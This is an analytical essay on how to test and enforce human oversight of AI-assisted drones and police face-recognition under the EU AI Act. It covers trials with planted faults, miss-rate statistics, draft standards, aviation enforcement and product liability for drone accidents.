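In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum describe a range of possible tests for Article 14 of the AI Act, from simple checklists to experiments with people. Their sample checklist items, which come almost directly from Article 14, include whether the overseer has been told about the tendency to trust software too much, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button.

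A checklist is much better at showing that oversight is inadequate than at showing that it works. An auditor can check the items quickly, and a missing stop button is a good reason to reject a system without any experiment. But a pilot supervising several drones can have the button, the training and the warning about automation bias, and still be looking at the wrong drone when a child runs into the garden.

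More detailed checklists only partly solve this. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the abilities in Article 14(4) into numbered questions about hiring software. Some are factual, such as whether more than one person oversees each case. Another is whether the interface supports effective oversight and reduces automation bias. A drone maker could answer yes in good faith, but nobody would know whether that was true without watching pilots use the interface.

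Trials measure what overseers do. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest having people monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right decisions. Trials are most important for automation bias, because a checklist can show that an officer attended a talk about the bias but not how much it affects the officer's decisions. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, though this figure does not show how often they were wrong.

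Checklists and trials are both hard to standardise. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that one could always add another item to a checklist, such as a required skill or a maximum shift length. If the items stay vague, a company can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. Trials need people who know how to run them, which small companies often lack, and the results may not carry over to other settings. A pilot who copes with five drones over farmland may not cope over a town, and a software update can invalidate last year's result.

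Some aims also lack an agreed right answer. Researchers can count how often officers fail to catch the fairground software's false matches for different groups of children, but somebody first has to decide how large a difference between the groups is acceptable.

Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two methods by running a trial where the checklist leaves doubt. For drones, it would make sense to require a trial whenever a missed fault could injure someone.

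### A trial for five drones

The medicine company could run such a trial in seven steps:

1. **Write down the claim.** For example, one pilot can supervise five drones on these routes by day and deal in time with six listed kinds of fault.
2. **Choose the pilots.** The company draws thirty at random from its roster, including new staff. The engineers who built the display would probably do better than the people who will use it.
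3. **Reproduce the work.** Pilots use the real screens in a simulator for a full shift, with the usual phone calls and paperwork.
4. **Plant the faults.** Someone outside the company picks random times at which a video picture freezes, a drone drifts off course, or a child appears in a garden that the software has marked as clear. Neither the pilots nor the staff in the room know the schedule.
5. **Record the responses**, including those to deliveries with nothing wrong.
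6. **Repeat the faults with no pilot.** If the drone's own safeguards would have prevented the harm anyway, the pilot gets no credit for preventing it.
7. **Judge the result** against a pass mark that the company and the authority fixed before the first session.

The faults have to be rare. In the Wing simulation described earlier, pilots responded better to a change in the weather once they had probably learned to expect it. A test with a fault every five minutes may therefore not show how a pilot would respond to faults that occur once a week.

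A trial by the provider is not enough by itself. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between provider and deployer. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer sets the shifts and the number of drones, so a good result in the provider's quiet laboratory is weak evidence of how well oversight will work on a busy evening at the medicine company.

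Four measures cover most of what the authority needs to know:

| Measure | What to count | Possible cause of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Faults noticed | Planted faults to which the pilot responds at all | Weak alerts or too many drones |
| Time to act | Commands that arrive while they can still prevent harm | Late alerts or a confusing display |
| Correct action | Responses on a list agreed beforehand | Poor training or unclear flight modes |
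| Needless interventions | Sound deliveries that the pilot stops | Oversensitive alerts or an overcautious pilot |

The share of commands that arrive in time matters more than the average time they take. If a pilot has eight seconds, many commands can be late even when the average is seven. A planted fault should count as a miss unless the pilot notices it and takes the right action in time.

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them and the available interventions work. If all thirty pilots miss a child because a tree hides her from the camera, more training will not help. The framework also covers risks that human intervention introduces, which is a good reason to include the last measure.

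### Three hundred faults without a miss

If the pilots deal correctly with every planted fault, how much this proves depends on how many faults there were. Pilots who miss 1% of faults have a 0.99 chance of handling any one fault correctly, and a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 4.9%, of handling 300 independent faults correctly. A higher miss rate would make a perfect score even less likely. After a perfect score on 300 faults, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

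The exact minimum is 299 faults. A handy approximation for the upper limit on the miss rate is three divided by the number of faults:

| Faults, with none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The trial needs 473 faults to support the same conclusion if the rules allow one miss, and 628 if they allow two. These longer trials can be fairer to good pilots, because a team that misses one fault in 200 is well within the 1% limit but has only about a 22% chance of catching all 299 faults in the shorter trial.

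The authority needs to see every attempt, because a team could otherwise repeat the trial until it passed by chance. A team with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing each time, and about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose one pilot in ten never recognises a frozen video picture. If the company tests three pilots with 100 faults each, there is a 73% chance that none has this weakness. With thirty pilots and ten faults each, the chance falls to 4%. Even then, a pilot who misses one fault is more likely to miss another, so the results are not fully independent and a careful statistician would demand more than 300 trials.

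A good overall result can also hide a weakness with one kind of fault. If the 300 faults include 50 of each of six kinds, a perfect score shows only that the miss rate for any one kind, such as children in gardens, is below about 6%. To show that it is below 1%, the company would need to stage about 300 faults of that kind.

Simulating 300 faults at a rate of one every two hours takes 600 hours, or 20 hours for each of the thirty pilots. A large operator could manage that, but a start-up with four pilots could not find thirty to test.

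Article 14 sets no numerical threshold for effective oversight. Whether a 1% miss rate is acceptable depends on how often faults occur and how much harm they do. If one delivery in 1,000 has a fault and pilots miss 1% of those faults, a company making 300,000 deliveries a year should expect three uncorrected faults. That may be acceptable if the faults send packages to the wrong garden, but hardly if they cause packages to fall on people.

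### Nine justified interventions out of 509

A trial that counts only missed faults can be passed by a pilot who stops every delivery, so needless interventions matter too. Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions to release a package and 10 of them are wrong. The pilot catches 90% of the wrong decisions but also stops 5% of the sound ones. On average, the results are:

| | Pilot stops the delivery | Pilot lets it go ahead | Total |
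|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound decisions | 499.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,990 |
| Total | 508.5 | 9,491.5 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of roughly 509 interventions (1.8%) are justified. The pilot also lowers the share of correct outcomes from 99.9% to about 95%. A legal standard based on accuracy alone would therefore favour removing the pilot, even though the pilot prevents nine out of ten dangerous drops.

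Whether this oversight is effective depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The pilot needlessly stops about 56 deliveries for each wrong release prevented, so the arrangement does more good than harm if a wrong release is more than 56 times as bad as a needless stop. That is easily true if a needless stop delays a routine prescription by an hour and a wrong release injures a child. It may be false if the drone is carrying adrenaline to someone with a severe allergic reaction. Since Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, harm from needless stops should count as well.

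At the same rates, needless stops could also wear the pilot down. After fifty in a row, a pilot may hesitate before the next one, and a manager may start asking about late deliveries. For half of the interventions to be justified, the pilot could needlessly stop only about 0.09% of sound deliveries, which may be unrealistic. Making needless stops less disruptive is probably easier. If the pilot can order the drone to hover for twenty seconds while they look again, the drone uses a little battery power and the patient hardly notices the delay.

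Trials can make these interventions look much better than they are. If one delivery in ten has a planted fault, the same pilot would make two justified interventions for every needless one. The researchers should report the 90% detection rate and the 5% false-alarm rate separately, so that the authority can recalculate the result for the real error rate.

### What existing procedures require

Existing and planned procedures do not yet amount to a trial like this:

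| Procedure | Evidence about the overseer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SORA, the risk assessment for drone flights | Declaration, supporting evidence or outside verification, depending on the risk | In use |
| EASA's human-factors objectives for AI | User testing, including trials for some objectives | Guidance |
| European standard on human oversight | Includes a clause on testing for automation bias | Draft |
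| Review of a new weapon | Whatever the state decides to collect | Binding duty, no set method |

SORA does not specify how well a pilot must perform. For the medicine drone, a declaration about the interface is enough, so the authority may never see a trial result.

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning goes further and says designers should do "rigorous user testing with as broad a range of predicted end users as possible". If the AI and a person work as a team, the applicant should show through user trials that the system's internal representation of the situation matches the person's understanding. For a drone, such trials could reveal that the software has switched to a new route while the pilot thinks it is still following the old one. The paper also says warnings about unsafe operating conditions should come early enough for someone to act on them.

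The 2024 paper only anticipated further guidance on one person managing several drones, which EASA puts at Level 3A. In September 2026, EASA suggested that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations". A trial with planted faults would be the most direct way to find out.

The aviation industry already knows how to run such sessions. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes an autumn 2025 study in which 21 commercial pilots used an AI assistant in a cockpit simulator, partly to find out how it affected their workload and awareness. Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) planned simulator exercises with airline pilots and set their performance measures in advance. Both projects were about crewed aircraft. With a group of 21 pilots, reaching a total of 300 planted faults would take only 14 or 15 per pilot.

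### The European standard

The AI Act relies on technical standards to fill in some of this detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications and help providers demonstrate compliance. The standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, is a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, has clauses on reaction times, overload and cases where it is technically impossible for a person to intervene in real time. It divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and later review.

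The draft separates awareness of automation bias from testing for it, which improves on Article 14. But the clause on testing shares one page with four other headings, so it can hardly contain a full trial protocol, and a provider might still have to choose the number of participants and the pass mark. The draft also covers independence between the people who review face-recognition matches, which matters for the two-person check at the fairground.

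DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026, and the public enquiry closed on 7 October. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary shortcut for AI standards, under which a draft that passes the enquiry skips the formal vote and its drafters address comments in the next version. If the shortcut applies to the oversight standard, a weak testing clause could remain in the first published version even if experts objected to it.

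BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as not specific to any sector and meant mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The standard therefore suits the maker of the fairground software better than the police who set the officers' shifts. Like Article 14, it does not apply directly to the medicine drone's flight software.

Logging has its own draft standard. A guide from the Spanish AI supervisor AESIA still listed logging, transparency and human oversight together in Part 1 of the series, but iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives the title of Part 1 as "Logging". The separation complicates testing, because testers cannot tell from a log whether oversight worked if the log omits what the overseer saw. A separate international draft, listed in DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comments until February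 2026.

### Trials in weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I does not prescribe a method for weapons reviews, so a state could test how often targeting software mistakes a tractor for a howitzer without ever testing the officer who approves the strikes. If the officer accepts nearly every suggestion, the strikes will have roughly the same error rate as the software.

A useful trial would place a few wrong targets among many correct ones and measure how often officers approve each kind. Mistakes have different consequences here than in a drone delivery. The reviewers should tolerate many needless refusals, because a needless refusal lets a military target escape, while a wrong approval may kill civilians. They also need to test officers at the speed expected in combat, because an officer who does well with five minutes per target may do badly with ten seconds. States do not have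 to publish their reviews, so outsiders usually cannot check whether anyone ran such a trial.

### When nobody can watch the flight

Some drones have to fly without any contact with their operators. Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021), in *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*, propose a way to oversee such flights. They start from a grid with three periods (before, during and after deployment) and three layers: the technology, the people who use it, and the institutions that supervise those people. They find that during deployment, no institution oversees an autonomous system and no person has continuing control over it.

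To fill the gaps, they adapt a method called the Glass Box. It treats the drone's software as a black box that nobody needs to open, and people check only what they can observe from outside:

- *Interpretation* takes place before deployment. People turn general values into requirements that someone can check, so that "lawfulness" becomes, for example, a ban on crossing a certain zone.
- *Observation* compares what the drone and its operator did with those requirements.
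- *Review* takes place afterwards. The people responsible answer for any violations, and the findings lead to better requirements for the next flight.

The example, based on operational norms of the Dutch Ministry of Defence, is a mission with an unarmed surveillance drone. Before launch, staff check that they have a map and suitable weather, and that they know the boundaries of the area of operation, of a restricted zone and of an area of electronic warfare. They then calculate a route, get approval and request a drone. After landing, somebody compares the actual route with these boundaries and notes any violations in a debriefing report.

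The method does not require the maker to reveal its software, or the people checking the flight to understand it. The medicine company could check flights that lose their links in the same way, by comparing each recorded route with the planned corridor.

Verdiesen and colleagues call their model a "toy example" and acknowledge that nobody can notice a violation or intervene during the flight. The observation for the "during" period takes place after landing. Their conclusion that such a process can "guarantee human oversight" is therefore too strong. Simulating the sequence of steps can show whether the procedure is coherent, but not whether people carry it out well. For example, a tired analyst might still approve a route that crosses the restricted zone.

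The example also leaves out what the drone films. Verdiesen and colleagues leave privacy, such as that of people in a nearby village, to later work. The example also doesn't test whether the recorded route is accurate. If an enemy fed the drone false satellite positions, the record could show no violation even though the drone had crossed the restricted zone.

Researchers could measure part of what is missing by slipping 300 altered flight records in among ordinary ones and counting how many the analysts catch. This would take much less time than staging 300 faults in a control room, because an analyst can check a record in minutes.

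Verdiesen and colleagues accept that staff may have to save time by checking only at random intervals. If analysts check one flight in ten, a single violation has a 90% chance of escaping notice. A software fault that recurs on every flight has an 88% chance of being checked at least once within twenty flights. Random checks therefore work reasonably well for finding persistent faults but poorly for finding isolated mistakes.

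### Emergencies that nobody can stage

One objection to testing with planted faults is that they include only faults somebody thought of, while a serious accident may involve a combination nobody imagined. Another is that a pilot in a simulator knows that no one can get hurt. EASA's 2024 paper, summarising the guidance on crew error in airliner cockpits, describes the probabilities of error as "impossible to predict".

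The objection is right that a miss rate below 1% applies only to the listed faults under the simulated conditions. It does not predict what a pilot will do in a storm when two systems fail at once. But many dangerous events are easy to imagine, such as a child in a garden, a frozen video feed or a helicopter on the same route, and a simulator can stage all of them safely. If pilots cannot handle these events, there is little reason to expect them to handle more unusual ones.

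Records of real flights can make the simulation more realistic. Under EASA's 2024 paper, applicants should provide a way to record the data needed to explain the AI system's behaviour and its interactions with the user. Accident investigators should be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs from the record, which may require images of what the user did at the workstation. For routine safety monitoring, the record should show trends over time and deviations from expected behaviour. Routine monitoring does not require a crash-protected recorder, so a delivery company could keep this data on the ground.

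The company could use such records in three ways:

- It can replay real incidents in the simulator with the outcome removed, so that pilots face events nobody had to invent.
- It can compare reaction times. If pilots answer a lost-link alert in four seconds in the simulator but nine in real operations, the simulator results are too optimistic.
- It can check the list of planted faults. If 10 of the last 50 real incidents were of kinds missing from the list, the trial covered at most 80% of what actually happens.

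However, records cannot replace trials. Ten thousand deliveries without an injury may mean the pilots are excellent, the software made few mistakes, or the gardens happened to be empty. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, the company needs about 300,000 deliveries, roughly the number Manna made before its pause, to collect 300 errors. Logs also tend to miss errors that nobody noticed. To find those, an independent reviewer has to check a random sample of flights in which the pilot did nothing.

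Drone companies could also test oversight by planting faults in real operations. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. A drone company could show a pilot an artificial image of a person below, while a second pilot watches the real picture and can take over. The first pilot would have a normal workload and would not know that the event was a test. The company would have to do this sparingly, because each artificial alarm takes attention away from drones that may need it.

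A good result applies only to the version the pilots used. If an update changes how the software recognises people, the company should at least repeat the tests of faults involving people. If the company moves from five drones per pilot to eight, it should repeat the whole trial.

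## Enforcement and liability

EU law does not require a company that delivers medicine by drone to test its pilots by deliberately introducing faults, so a failure of oversight may go unnoticed until someone is hurt. The consequences depend on who operates the drone. An aviation authority can ground a delivery company. A police force using face recognition answers mainly to data protection authorities, and no EU body can inspect an army's drones.

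### What aviation authorities can do

Each member state designates at least one authority to enforce Regulation 2019/947. The authority's tasks include auditing and inspecting operators outside the open category, and limiting, suspending or revoking their authorisations (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2025).

In the roofer example, the pilot had 12 seconds and needed 13. An inspector who timed the pilots could discover this before an accident. The authority would not have to show that anyone was to blame, because an authorisation depends on safety measures that are "adequate and sufficiently robust". If the company listed the pilot's intervention as one of those measures and the pilot can't intervene in time, the authority has grounds to limit the drones' speed, reduce the number of drones per pilot or suspend the flights. It may also conclude that the flights are too risky unless the drone's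 design is certified, which would require the maker to get involved.

A company that flies abroad deals with two authorities. If it is registered in Belgium and delivers in Luxembourg, the Luxembourg authority checks whether the safety measures suit the local conditions, but the authorisation remains Belgian. Luxembourg inspectors who found overworked pilots could restrict flights there, but would have to persuade their Belgian colleagues to suspend the authorisation.

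### Reports of accidents and near misses

Drone operators must report safety-related occurrences under Regulation 376/2014, which covers civil aviation generally. With narrow exceptions, authorities may not use these reports to attribute blame or liability, because a pilot who fears punishment is less likely to admit missing an alert. The injured roofer therefore cannot count on the reports as evidence and needs the company's own logs.

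Near misses are easy to overlook. If a stop command arrives late but the wind has slowed the drone enough that it stops two metres from a scaffold, the operator may not regard the late command as an occurrence. National authorities can address this without new legislation, because each authorisation must specify which events the operator has to report beyond those in the general regulation. An authority could require operators to report every stop command that arrives too late and every alert that goes unanswered for ten seconds.

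Regulation 2019/947 requires operators to report safety problems to the holder of the design approval only if the drone's design is certified. The medicine drone's design is not certified, so its manufacturer, which could make the alert sound earlier, may never hear about the problem unless the operator or an authority reports it.

### Recalls of drones with a class mark

Many drones carry a class label, from C0 to C6, showing what kinds of flight they are built for. Market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, enforce the design rules for these drones. Under Regulation 2019/945 (EUR-Lex, 2025), an authority with sufficient reason to believe that a drone presents a risk must evaluate it. If the drone breaks the rules, the authority must order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company fails to act, the authority can take the drone off the national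 market. Other member states must then do the same, unless a member state or the Commission objects within three months.

If a drone in "follow-me" mode takes four seconds to respond when its pilot presses the button to regain control, the maker can argue that the drone complies, because the Regulation requires that the pilot be able to regain control but sets no time limit. But an authority can order the recall of a compliant drone that endangers people, which is one of the few cases in EU drone law where a working button is not enough to protect the maker.

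These recall powers do not apply to the medicine drone, which flies under an authorisation and needs no class label. The aviation authority can stop the medicine company from using the drone, but cannot use them to recall the same model from other operators.

### Penalties for pilots and operators

The Basic Regulation leaves penalties largely to the member states and requires only that they be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The same violation can therefore carry a much heavier penalty in one country than in another. Tageblatt's *Zivilluftfahrtbehörde plant härtere Strafen für Drohnenpiloten* (2026) reports that Luxembourg's aviation authority was working on higher penalties in September 2026, after drone sightings had halted operations at the country's airport twice within a few days.

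Higher penalties may deter people from flying near airports. When an intervention comes too late, penalising the operator would usually make more sense than penalising the pilot.

Case law offers little guidance on liability when a drone pilot had no chance to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomous Drones and Legal Uncertainties* (Hartmann, Jueptner et al., 2022) discusses no decision about such a pilot and describes English law on autonomous drones as not well developed. It does mention Robert Knowles, who in 2014 became the first person successfully prosecuted in the UK for flying a drone dangerously and illegally. He paid an £800 fine for flying in restricted airspace and too close to a road bridge, offences that both concern where the drone was.

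### Police and border drones

The AI Act has its own enforcement system for the fairground software. For biometric systems used in policing and border control, member states must assign market surveillance to a data protection authority or a similarly independent body. Once the high-risk duties apply, this body can demand technical documents, order corrections and take the software off the market.

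Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
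- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

If officers detain someone because of a false match, the provider may have to report it as a breach of fundamental rights. The provider probably has nothing to report if both officers checking the match wrongly confirm it but the patrol happens to notice the mistake before approaching the person, even though oversight failed. Aviation reporting is better in this respect because it also covers events that could have caused harm but did not.

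Police forces must inform the provider of serious incidents, but they may withhold "sensitive operational data", meaning data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The provider may therefore know very little about what happened. If a report omits the pictures or the officers' reactions, the provider may be unable to tell whether the screen was confusing or the officers were tired.

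The Act sets these ceilings for fines:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practice under Article 5 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breach of a provider's or deployer's duties, including those on oversight | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A manufacturer with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million for software that people cannot oversee, while a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €600,000.

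Each member state decides whether, and how far, its public authorities can be fined. A police force whose commander makes officers respond to every match could therefore breach Article 26 without being fined. Even where fines are allowed, an order to stop using the software would probably be more effective, because a fine on a police force only moves money between public budgets. Frontex is an EU agency, so the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees it and can fine it up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice and €750,000 for other breaches of the Act.

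The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, but authorities can already enforce two sets of rules. One is the ban on live face recognition without a valid exception and authorisation. If a court refuses authorisation for an urgent search that has begun, the police must stop at once and delete the data and results. The other is data protection law. Under Directive 2016/680, police must assess the likely effects of high-risk data processing before they start, and a data protection authority can restrict or ban it. The authority could use that assessment to ask how officers check matches, but until December 2027 it cannot penalise a provider under Article 14 for a screen that makes proper checking impossible.

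### Military drones

The Commission can enforce the conditions in funding agreements for drones developed with money from the European Defence Fund. It can check compliance during the project, stop payments and recover money after a serious breach. EU auditors can examine the accounts. If a consortium promised a mode in which a soldier confirms each target but delivered a prototype without it, the Commission could reclaim the grant. It could not do so if the consortium delivered a working mode and an army left it switched off.

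The EU's Court of Justice has jurisdiction over such funding decisions because the Fund rests on the EU's powers over industry and research. It has very little jurisdiction over foreign and security policy, where the treaties mostly limit it to reviewing sanctions against individuals and ruling on the boundary with other EU powers. In *KS and KD* (2024), a case about the EU's mission in Kosovo, the Court held that it can also hear claims about acts not directly related to political or strategic choices. It might therefore hear a claim about a failure to staff a control room on an EU mission, but it could not hear one about a decision to use armed drones. A strike by a member state's own forces is normally a matter for that state.

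National courts have been cautious about holding states responsible for strikes abroad. In 2009, a German colonel called in an airstrike on two captured fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan, killing many civilians. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected claims by the victims' relatives in 2016, holding that the ordinary law on state liability does not cover German forces in combat abroad. In 2025, the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint by two Yemenis about American drone strikes that relied on the Ramstein air base in Germany. The court accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad, but only where there is a serious danger of systematic violations of international law.

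These rulings suggest that victims of an autonomous drone would struggle in a German court even if they could prove that nobody was supervising it. This would be hard to prove in any case, since states can keep the weapons review secret and may also classify the mission data.

Criminal law offers another route, but a narrow one. Article 28 of the International Criminal Court's statute makes commanders responsible for crimes by their forces that they should have known about and failed to prevent. This standard is lower than the intent the statute normally requires. But Article 28 applies only if someone under the commander's control has committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one. A commander who ignored warnings about a drone's software would therefore not be responsible under Article 28 if no soldier had the necessary intent.

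### The fallen drone

Civil liability, the duty to compensate someone for harm, is easier to establish than criminal guilt. Hartmann and colleagues consider an autonomous drone inspecting a bridge. The operator is qualified, has permission for the flight and has broken no rules. The avoidance system fails, and the drone hits the bridge and falls on a passer-by.

In both countries they examine, somebody has to pay even if nobody was careless:

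| | Germany | England |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays regardless of fault | The "Halter", who uses the drone for their own account and controls its use | The owner, or someone who has hired the drone without crew for more than 14 days |
| Limit on the amount | Yes, depending on the drone's weight | None |
| Reduction if the victim was partly to blame | Yes | Yes |
| Claims against others at fault | Yes, without a limit | Yes |

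New EU law no longer binds England, but the comparison shows that national law decides much of the outcome. German liability is so strict that the Halter (keeper) pays even if lightning brings the drone down. But victims normally lose this claim if they do not notify the Halter within three months of learning of the damage and who is liable.

The German limit can leave much of a badly injured person's loss uncovered. Hartmann and colleagues give a maximum of €36,000 a year for a person who can no longer work. If the roofer loses €50,000 a year, strict liability leaves €14,000 of it uncovered each year. Over 30 years the shortfall is €420,000, which he can recover only by proving that somebody was at fault or that the drone was defective.

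The strict liability rules protect an employed pilot quite well, because the owner or Halter has to pay. A self-employed pilot who owns the drone is much worse off and has to pay, or rely on insurance, even for an accident that no human could have prevented. Commercial operators must have third-party insurance, and Hartmann and colleagues found insurers willing to provide it.

Critics call the English system punitive for an operator who cannot override the avoidance software and so depends entirely on the companies that made it. They also think it gives those companies less reason to improve their products. The second criticism is only partly right, because an insurer that has paid a claim may try to recover the money from the manufacturer, and operators can choose safer drones. But an operator with little bargaining power may find a claim against a large manufacturer too slow and expensive.

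### The new Product Liability Directive

The injured person can also claim directly from the manufacturer. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software alone is a product. The new directive counts software as a product, so the injured person could sue the company that wrote the collision-avoidance software as well as the drone's maker.

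Which directive applies generally depends on when the individual drone was sold, not on when its model was first sold. If two identical drones are sold on 8 and 10 December, the old directive covers the first and the new directive covers the second. A software update that substantially changes the first drone may bring it under the new directive.

The roofer would not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the drone was defective and that the defect caused his injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A drone whose alert always comes too late for a human to act on may well be defective, particularly if the manufacturer advertised it as safe under human supervision. The manufacturer could reply that it designed the alert for 15 metres per second and that the operator flew at 20. If the manual stated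 this limit clearly, the operator would be the more obvious party to sue. If the software let the drone fly at 20 without a warning, a court might still find a defect, since manufacturers have to consider foreseeable use.

Three features of the Directive help when the facts are technical:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court must presume that the drone was defective, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.
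- The court must make the same presumption if the drone broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- If the claimant faces excessive difficulty because of technical complexity, it may be enough to show that a defect is likely.

The presumption about safety requirements will often not help a victim suing the medicine drone's maker, because no general EU rule requires that a pilot be able to override the drone's software. Disclosure may not help either, because a manufacturer can only hand over records that exist.

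If a defect and a mistake by a third party, such as the pilot, together cause an injury, the manufacturer remains liable to the victim for the whole loss and has to settle the shares with the operator afterwards. Calling the pilot a "safeguard" in the manual does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

The Directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and data. It does not cover the humiliation of a wrongful stop, so the father at the fairground would have to rely on data protection law or national rules on state liability.

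### The withdrawn AI liability proposal

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on claims against people at fault in providing or using AI. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The proposal would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. For providers of high-risk systems, relevant faults included failing to design the system for effective human oversight under Article 14.

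The proposal's withdrawal matters fairly little for drone accidents where national law already makes the owner or Halter pay without proof of fault. Its rule on Article 14 would not have helped a claim against the medicine drone's maker either. The withdrawal matters more for people harmed by police software, who usually have to prove both fault and causation and rarely have access to the logs.

### Who pays for the roofer

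Applying German law as Hartmann and colleagues describe it, together with the new Directive, gives these results:

| | The pilot had 12 seconds and needed 13 | The pilot had 30 seconds and was watching football |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Owes nothing, unless the pilot is also the Halter | Probably negligent |
| Operator | Pays as Halter, and without a limit if its speed or staffing was negligent | Pays as Halter, and may also be liable for the employee's negligence |
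| Manufacturer | Pays if the late alert was a defect | Pays only if some other defect contributed |

The result in the middle column holds only if a record shows when the alert sounded.

### Logs

A duty to log would be the cheapest way to secure such a record. Suppose the medicine company records the pilot's screen at two megabits per second for the whole flight, about 800 seconds there and back. Each delivery would produce 200 megabytes. At 300,000 deliveries a year, keeping recordings for 30 days would take about 5 terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk.

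The greater drawback is the loss of privacy, since the recordings show people's gardens and track every employee's reactions. Automatic deletion after 30 days, unless someone reports an incident, would limit this harm. Keeping logs also does not prevent incidents by itself, and a company can lose or discard logs that would count against it. The law would therefore need to treat a missing record as evidence against whoever had to keep it.

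The Commission has so far concentrated on records that identify who is flying a drone. Its *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) announced a "Drone Security Package" to strengthen the identification and accountability of operators and pilots. Unmanned Airspace gives the third quarter of 2026 as the target date. Drones in the specific category that fly below 120 metres must already broadcast their position and the pilot's, which helps police find whoever is flying over an airport. In the case of the medicine drone, investigators can easily find the pilot but lack evidence of what the pilot could see and do.

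### Audits

Independent auditors could catch problems such as one pilot supervising too many drones before an accident, whereas logs show them only afterwards. Auditors cost much more than logs because they need time with each operator. The Action Plan reports that operational authorisations in the EU rose from around 700 to over 3,400. Auditing each one for five days a year would take 17,000 working days, or about 77 full-time auditors. The EU as a whole could afford this, but small authorities would struggle to find people who understand both aviation and human performance.

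Authorities would do better to concentrate on flights over people in which one pilot supervises several drones. The Commission plans to stop requiring advance approval for some flights. If it does, audits will become more important, because an inspection may be an official's first close look at the operation. A planned "Trusted Drone Label" would rely on independent verification, but it covers the product's security and resilience, not the operator's staffing.

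### Duties on designers

A binding duty on designers would cover problems that an operator cannot fix, such as a release mechanism that ignores the stop command. Injured people could also rely on it as a mandatory requirement under the Product Liability Directive. Most of the cost would come from development. A €1 million redesign adds €500 to the cost of each drone if the maker sells 2,000, but €20,000 if it sells only 50, which may keep the drone off the market.

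The duty should therefore be narrow. It should cover at least the release of cargo over places where people may be, but it should not include a general right to override collision avoidance.

### Conditions in public procurement

Public buyers can act sooner than lawmakers. The EU has made more than half a billion euros available from its home affairs funds for surveillance and counter-drone technology, according to *EU boosts counter-drone efforts with €130m funding injection* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Part of this money pays for surveillance drones for Frontex and the member states. Contracts for these drones could require complete logs, a tested override and results from trials with the officers who will use them.

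Such contract conditions could cover software that tracks boats, whether or not it counts as high-risk, and could apply well before December 2027. Armies could use them too, including for drones bought with EU-backed loans. Suppliers would charge more, and some small firms might not bid. The conditions would not apply to private delivery companies, and they work only if the buyer is willing to reject a drone that fails to meet them. An army or border agency that needs equipment quickly may accept the drone anyway, and someone injured by it usually cannot enforce a contract between the buyer and the supplier.
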